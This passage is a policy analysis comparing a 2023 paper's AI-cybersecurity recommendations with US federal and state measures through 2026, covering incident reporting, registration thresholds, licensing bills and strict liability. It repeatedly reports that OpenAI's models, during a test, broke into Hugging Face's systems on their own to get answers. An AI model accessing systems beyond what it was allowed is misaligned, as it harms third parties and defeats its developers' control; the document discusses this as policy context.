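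In its March 2026 cyber strategy, the White House also promised to secure AI systems and the data centres that run them, and to use AI agents to defend networks. Chaudhry and Klein, by contrast, were mainly worried about what attackers would do with AI. The strategy is only a few pages long, so most of the tasks and deadlines have to come from elsewhere.

The incident response plan matters more in an emergency because it determines which agency does what. The existing plan dates from 2016, and CISA published a draft update for comment in December 2024. A month later, CISA issued a separate, voluntary guide for companies and agencies on sharing information about attacks on AI systems. If a model broke into several hospitals by itself, as OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, responders would need to know who can order the developer to shut it down, and the guide does not establish who has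 that authority.

None of these strategies binds private companies. They can direct federal agencies, but a new administration can replace them.

### Standards for AI in cyber defence and infrastructure

Chaudhry and Klein wanted AI systems to meet minimum standards of "transparency, predictability and robustness" before anyone used them for cybersecurity in critical industries. They also wanted infrastructure to meet binding cybersecurity standards that accounted for AI-enabled attacks. They asked the government to base these standards on two executive orders, from 2013 and 2017, and on the cybersecurity framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

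The framework was an awkward basis for binding rules because NIST wrote it as voluntary guidance for infrastructure operators, and the 2017 order made it compulsory only for federal agencies. Chaudhry and Klein also overlooked NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which came out nine months before their paper. It too is voluntary, but it deals directly with whether AI systems are secure, reliable and explainable.

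NIST addressed the subject much more directly in December 2025, when it published a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile. The profile applies NIST's cybersecurity framework to three tasks: securing AI systems, using AI in cyber defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. The last two correspond closely to the paper's two requests. In the same month, CISA and its foreign partners published guidance on AI in operational technology, the equipment that controls physical processes such as water treatment. They advised operators to consider whether they need AI for the task, to keep people involved in decisions, and to make sure the plant can fall back to a safe state if the AI fails.

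This is sensible advice, but an operator can ignore it. A binding standard would need a test that a product can fail, and the terms "predictability" and "robustness" don't provide one. For example, an intrusion detector might examine a million events a day, ten of which are real attacks. If it catches 99% of the attacks and raises a false alarm for 0.1% of the harmless events, it will produce about ten correct alarms and a thousand false ones, so only about 1% of its alarms will be real. This detector is about 99.9% accurate and could pass a test of overall accuracy, but the staff of a small water company might soon stop reading its alarms. A useful standard would have to limit false alarms to what the staff can handle, and require the test to be repeated after someone has tried to poison the training data.

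Another obstacle is that no single agency can impose such rules. Federal regulators enforce cybersecurity standards for the power companies that run the main transmission grid. Water companies are much less regulated. In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cybersecurity in their inspections of water systems, but several states and industry groups sued, and the agency withdrew the instruction in October, the month the paper appeared. Chaudhry and Klein did not discuss who had the legal power to enforce their standards.

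The paper named CISA only once, among several bodies the government should coordinate with on these standards. FLI's February 2024 submission gave the agency a far larger role. CISA can issue binding directives only to civilian federal agencies. Under a 2021 directive, for example, it keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit and sets deadlines for those agencies to fix them. A power company may use the list but does not have to.

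President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for CISA directives and a clearinghouse for software flaws. The directives can improve the government's own networks but do not set binding standards for infrastructure. The clearinghouse may help more widely, since most of the flaws found in Project Glasswing had not reached a maintainer after five months. A central body could remove duplicate reports and send out the most dangerous ones first, but it would not produce patches or install them at sites such as power stations. The paper's call for minimum standards before AI is used in cyber defence remains unmet.

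### Reporting of incidents

Chaudhry and Klein did not propose requiring anyone to report a cyberattack, a theft of model weights or an AI system out of control. The omission is surprising because Congress had passed a law in March 2022 that would require infrastructure operators to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours, once the agency had written the detailed rules. They could have proposed the same duty for AI developers. Without reports, the government cannot warn other companies about an attacker's methods, and nobody can tell whether security requirements are working.

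The three state laws now fill part of this gap. They require developers to report "critical safety incidents":

| State | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| New York (from 2027) | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| Illinois (law in force from 2027) | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours |

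In New York and Illinois, the reporting period can start as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, even if it isn't certain. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to notify an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms both deadlines for the Illinois law.

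The definition of an incident is much weaker than the deadlines. In all three states, unauthorised access to weights, or theft of them, counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service copied a leading model and used it quietly, the developer would not have to report the theft under that clause. By the time someone was hurt, the thief might have had the model for years, and investigators might be unable to connect the injury to the theft.

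New York's first version was better. According to the National Law Review, it required developers to report incidents, including theft, unauthorised access and inadvertent release of weights, that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The final law, published by the New York State Senate as the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced that version with one close to California's. This gave developers nearly uniform rules, but the state lost the chance to learn of a theft while it could still act.

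The accident at OpenAI in July 2026 would probably not have qualified either. Nobody was injured, and the damage was far below the laws' $1 billion threshold for catastrophic risk. The remaining clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A lawyer could argue that the escape met this test, but OpenAI could argue that its models had only looked for a way to get the answers and had not deceived anyone.

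## What did the paper ask for on registration, licensing and liability, and where does that stand?

None of the paper's three general recommendations was federal law in December 2026. A requirement that developers report their largest training runs lasted less than fifteen months before President Trump revoked the order that imposed it. Six companies have promised to hire outside auditors, but no federal law requires a licence to release a model. Strict liability has made the least progress of the three.

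### Registration and customer checks

Chaudhry and Klein wanted developers to register when they acquired large amounts of computing power for training, though the paper does not define "large", and to register again for the training runs. Officials would then know about a powerful model months before its release, while they could still ask how the developer planned to test and protect it.

President Biden's order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry, to require companies to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic). They had to describe how they protected the model's weights and how it had done in red-team tests. They also had to report any cluster of computers capable of 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the training threshold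 in just under 12 days.

Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of training data can estimate the number of operations. A model with *N* weights, trained on *D* word fragments, takes about 6*ND* operations. For each fragment, the computer needs about two operations per weight to make a prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, has 405 billion weights and learned from about 15.6 trillion fragments:

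6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is a little over a third of the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the order probably did not cover any model that existed when Biden signed it.

The main objection to such a threshold is that it measures the computing power used to train a model, not how dangerous the model is. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that pace held, a developer in December 2026 could use about 4 × 10^24 operations to match a model trained with 10^26 in October 2023, and would not have to report it. But computing power is one of the few things a developer knows before training starts. A threshold can therefore give early warning, as long as officials lower it from time to time and do not treat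 every model below it as safe.

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had proposed making the reports quarterly but had not finished the rule. Trump's own order of 2 June 2026 relies on a classified test of a model's cyber ability instead of a computing threshold. Cyber ability is closer to what worried Chaudhry and Klein, and testing for it could catch a small model that is unusually good at hacking. But nobody can test a model until it exists, so the government learns of the danger later. Keeping the test secret makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the test is any good.

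The 10^26 figure still appears in state law and in the FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026. Under the July version, a company that trains a model with that much compute must register with a new Commerce Department official if it also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The paper leaves open who counts as an advanced developer. The bill settles this, but a well-funded laboratory with no revenue could stay off the register, however large its training runs. The bill also registers companies rather than individual runs, so officials would learn less than Chaudhry and Klein wanted.

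The same bill, the FRONTIER Act, does fix a weakness in the state laws, which count the theft of weights as a reportable incident only if someone is hurt. The bill makes unauthorised access to weights reportable even if no one is hurt.

Know Your Customer rules could apply either to cloud companies, which rent out the computers for training, or to AI developers, which sell access to finished models. Biden's officials focused on cloud companies, and in January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify their foreign customers' identities and report any who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finalised the rule when Biden left office. The proposal rested partly on an order by Biden and partly on one about customer identity that Trump had signed in January 2021, so it kept some of its legal basis after Biden's order was revoked.

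The paper asks developers to know their customers, and the federal government has done even less about this. Anthropic applied a strict voluntary version when it limited Mythos Preview to selected partners. Checks make each false account more expensive and leave records for investigators, though serious attackers still lie about who they are. The thousands of fraudulent accounts that Anthropic found show that they can do so on a large scale, and banks have the same trouble with money launderers. Developers could require checks only for the most dangerous abilities, so that someone who wants help with a letter does not have to send in a passport.

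### Audits and licences before release

The licence proposed in the paper would depend on an audit that checks a system against minimum standards of safety, security and reliability. The audit would include red-teaming, partly to see whether people could easily use the system for attacks. Chaudhry and Klein wanted the audit done before release because a system is harder to contain afterwards.

Licensing was a fairly mainstream idea in 2023. That September, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework under which an independent oversight body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models. OpenAI also advocated licensing powerful models at the time, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the think tank CSIS. Federal interest then faded. The Trump administration spent months dismissing the security risks of AI and trying to override state safety laws, until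 Mythos Preview brought what Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls a remarkable shift.

The shift did not extend to licensing. In his June 2026 order, Trump invited developers to give the government up to 30 days of early access to a new model, and expressly stated that the order created no mandatory licence. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the reviews as voluntary. At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House that included independent audits. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

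The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by the Director of National Intelligence. They agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. It is also odd that they may start work a month before there are any standards to check. The auditors have no power to stop a release. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", which would cover accidents like the one at Hugging Face.

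Three bills in Congress would let the government do so. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| Bill | Who would test models | Government power over release |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Independent organisations | The government can block dangerous models |
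| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them |

The MONITOR Act is closest to what the paper asked for. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, which suggests that "voluntary" reviews carry more weight than the order's wording implies. They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, partly because its tests would also cover models that a company uses only internally. The paper's proposed licence applied only to deployment, so it would not have covered those models or the test in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

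Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months, but the power to issue emergency orders would take effect almost immediately. Its sponsors call it "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws, according to the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The revised FRONTIER Act also leaves stronger state laws in place, whereas its July version would have stopped states from imposing new duties like those in the California, New York and Illinois laws.

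#### Who would license, and by what standard?

Chaudhry and Klein did not say which agency should issue licences. Under all three bills, the job would go to a new regulator in the Commerce Department, which already has a centre that tests AI models. The centre's independence is in some doubt. In November 2026 its staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A regulator that takes instructions from the White House might approve a favoured company's model or hold up a critic's.

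It is also unclear who could do the audits. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government must do them at first, because no private market for them exists yet. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) also thinks government assessment could be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier laboratories. It warns that any such requirement is limited by the agency's staff and tools. An agency with too few testers must either delay safe models or approve dangerous ones.

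The paper does not define its "minimum standards for safety, security, and reliability". The July version of the FRONTIER Act does include a test, in which the auditor decides whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. This is hard to apply because the auditor would have to put a value on scientific discoveries that may never come and on disasters that have never happened. A very useful model could also pass with a risk that the public would reject, since the people who benefit from it may not be the people it harms. A list of specific tests, such as whether the model can take over a defended network, would be cruder but easier to enforce.

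#### The charge of regulatory capture

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for more than the paper did in his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. Under his plan, companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture".

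Large companies can sometimes gain from strict rules because they can afford lawyers and auditors and their smaller rivals can't. Amodei's company, Anthropic, is one of the largest, so it is reasonable to suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. But a self-interested motive does not make a rule bad, and legislators can exempt small companies. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, only developers that have spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years and have more than $5 billion in revenue need continuous outside assessment. The official in charge could raise these thresholds, but no power to lower them appears in the summary. Amodei's waiting period would also slow Anthropic.

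Sacks's objection is stronger against licences for openly released models. If a licence required companies to monitor users and withdraw models that prove dangerous, a company that publishes its models' weights couldn't comply. The licence would ban its whole way of doing business, which would benefit companies like Anthropic that sell access and can meet those conditions. Congress would have to decide whether the danger of a particular open model justifies that.

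None of the bills is close to passing. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing for a vote on their own bill that month (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Trump opposed federal legislation. Bills that haven't passed lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

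### Strict liability for cyberattacks

In the paper's last recommendation, Chaudhry and Klein wanted developers to pay whenever their systems "facilitate or cause harm", however careful the developers had been. The heading, "Clarify Liability", undersells this, because Congress could also clarify the law by exempting developers altogether.

An invented example shows how this differs from negligence. Suppose a developer can spend $4 million a year on a safeguard that cuts the yearly chance of a $500 million cyberattack from 2% to 1%. The expected harm falls from $10 million to $5 million, so the safeguard is worth its price. In an American case of 1947, Judge Learned Hand reasoned in much the same way: it is careless to omit a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it prevents. The developer's expected yearly cost depends on the rule and on what the victim can prove:

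| Rule | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $10 million | $9 million |
| Negligence, if the court understands the safeguard | $10 million | $4 million |
| Negligence, if the victim cannot prove carelessness | $0 | $4 million |

A developer that wants to save money buys the safeguard in the first two cases but not in the last. The argument for strict liability is therefore strongest where courts find it hard to judge whether a developer was careful. Chaudhry and Klein had a good point, because AI systems are opaque and outsiders rarely know which precautions were available.

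Strict liability also affects whether a developer releases a model. If this model would earn $3 million a year after the cost of the safeguard, a careful developer would release it under negligence. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to lose $2 million and would not release it. Withholding the model is right if the profit reflects its full value, but users often gain far more from software than they pay for it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How should AI liability work* warns that liability could bring the dynamism of American software "to a dramatic halt". Software makers have long escaped most of the liability that other manufacturers face, so strict liability would be a large change.

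#### Criminals, small companies and open weights

Courts often refuse to hold a manufacturer responsible for a stranger's deliberate crime, such as a cyberattack. But the criminal may be unknown, abroad or penniless, while the AI developer may be able to prevent the crime cheaply. The Institute for Law and AI told senators that existing law will do too little to deter criminal misuse of AI, partly for this reason and partly because of other limits on liability.

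The word "facilitate" covers too much. A model that corrects the spelling in a phishing email has facilitated the fraud, even though the criminal could have used a dictionary. Making the developer pay for the whole loss would punish it for a crime it could hardly have prevented. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk contains a better limit, since it covers help with a cyber weapon only if that help is "not otherwise publicly available". A court applying that limit would need expert evidence to decide what an attacker could have found elsewhere, but it would not have to judge how careful the developer had been.

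Strict liability also fails when the harm exceeds what the developer owns. If the developer in the example had only $100 million, it could never pay more than that, so the safeguard would save it 1% of $100 million, or $1 million a year. It would not spend $4 million on the safeguard unless it had at least $400 million to lose. Even a rich company might not be able to cover damage on the scale of the NotPetya attack. Chaudhry and Klein did not mention insurance, but *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) recommends combining strict liability for some AI harms with compulsory insurance, so that an insurer has the money to cover the damage and a reason to demand safeguards.

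Liability is harder to apply to openly released weights, because the developer cannot fix a model that thousands of people have copied, and any of them can remove its safeguards. If the developer had to pay for all the harm they did with it, few companies or universities could insure against the risk of releasing a capable model. Some people would welcome that, but others would point out that defenders also rely on open models, as Hugging Face did during the attack by OpenAI's models. A foreign developer with no American assets could also ignore a judgment against it. The paper doesn't discuss any of this, or say who should pay for harm done with stolen weights. Making the developer pay would give it a strong reason to protect them.

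#### Current law and bills

Liability law remains unsettled. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, lists the choice between strict and fault-based liability as an open question in *Liability Rules and Standards*. In its 2026 prospectus, Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", according to Duball. Victims of cyberattacks face a further obstacle because most of their losses are financial, and American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial loss.

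Legislators have proposed several approaches, but none quite matches the paper's. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products (Faegre Drinker, 2025). Product law normally requires a defect, and a model that does what a criminal asks may not have one. A Senate draft of September 2026 would impose a duty of care, which is closer to negligence (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which fits the accidents of 2026 better than deliberate criminal use.

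Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, considers two alternatives to ordinary lawsuits. Legislators could give developers immunity in return for audits and openness, or set up a fund that pays victims regardless of fault. Immunity would encourage developers to accept audits but remove their reason to do more than the auditor requires. A fund would pay victims quickly but do little for safety unless riskier developers paid more into it.

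Courts may act before Congress does. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action in San Francisco over the Hugging Face break-in, under California's computer fraud law. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI cannot defend itself by saying its models acted autonomously. A California law in force since January 2026 supports them by barring developers and users of AI from using that defence. They still have to prove the rest of their case, including that OpenAI's conduct caused them harm.
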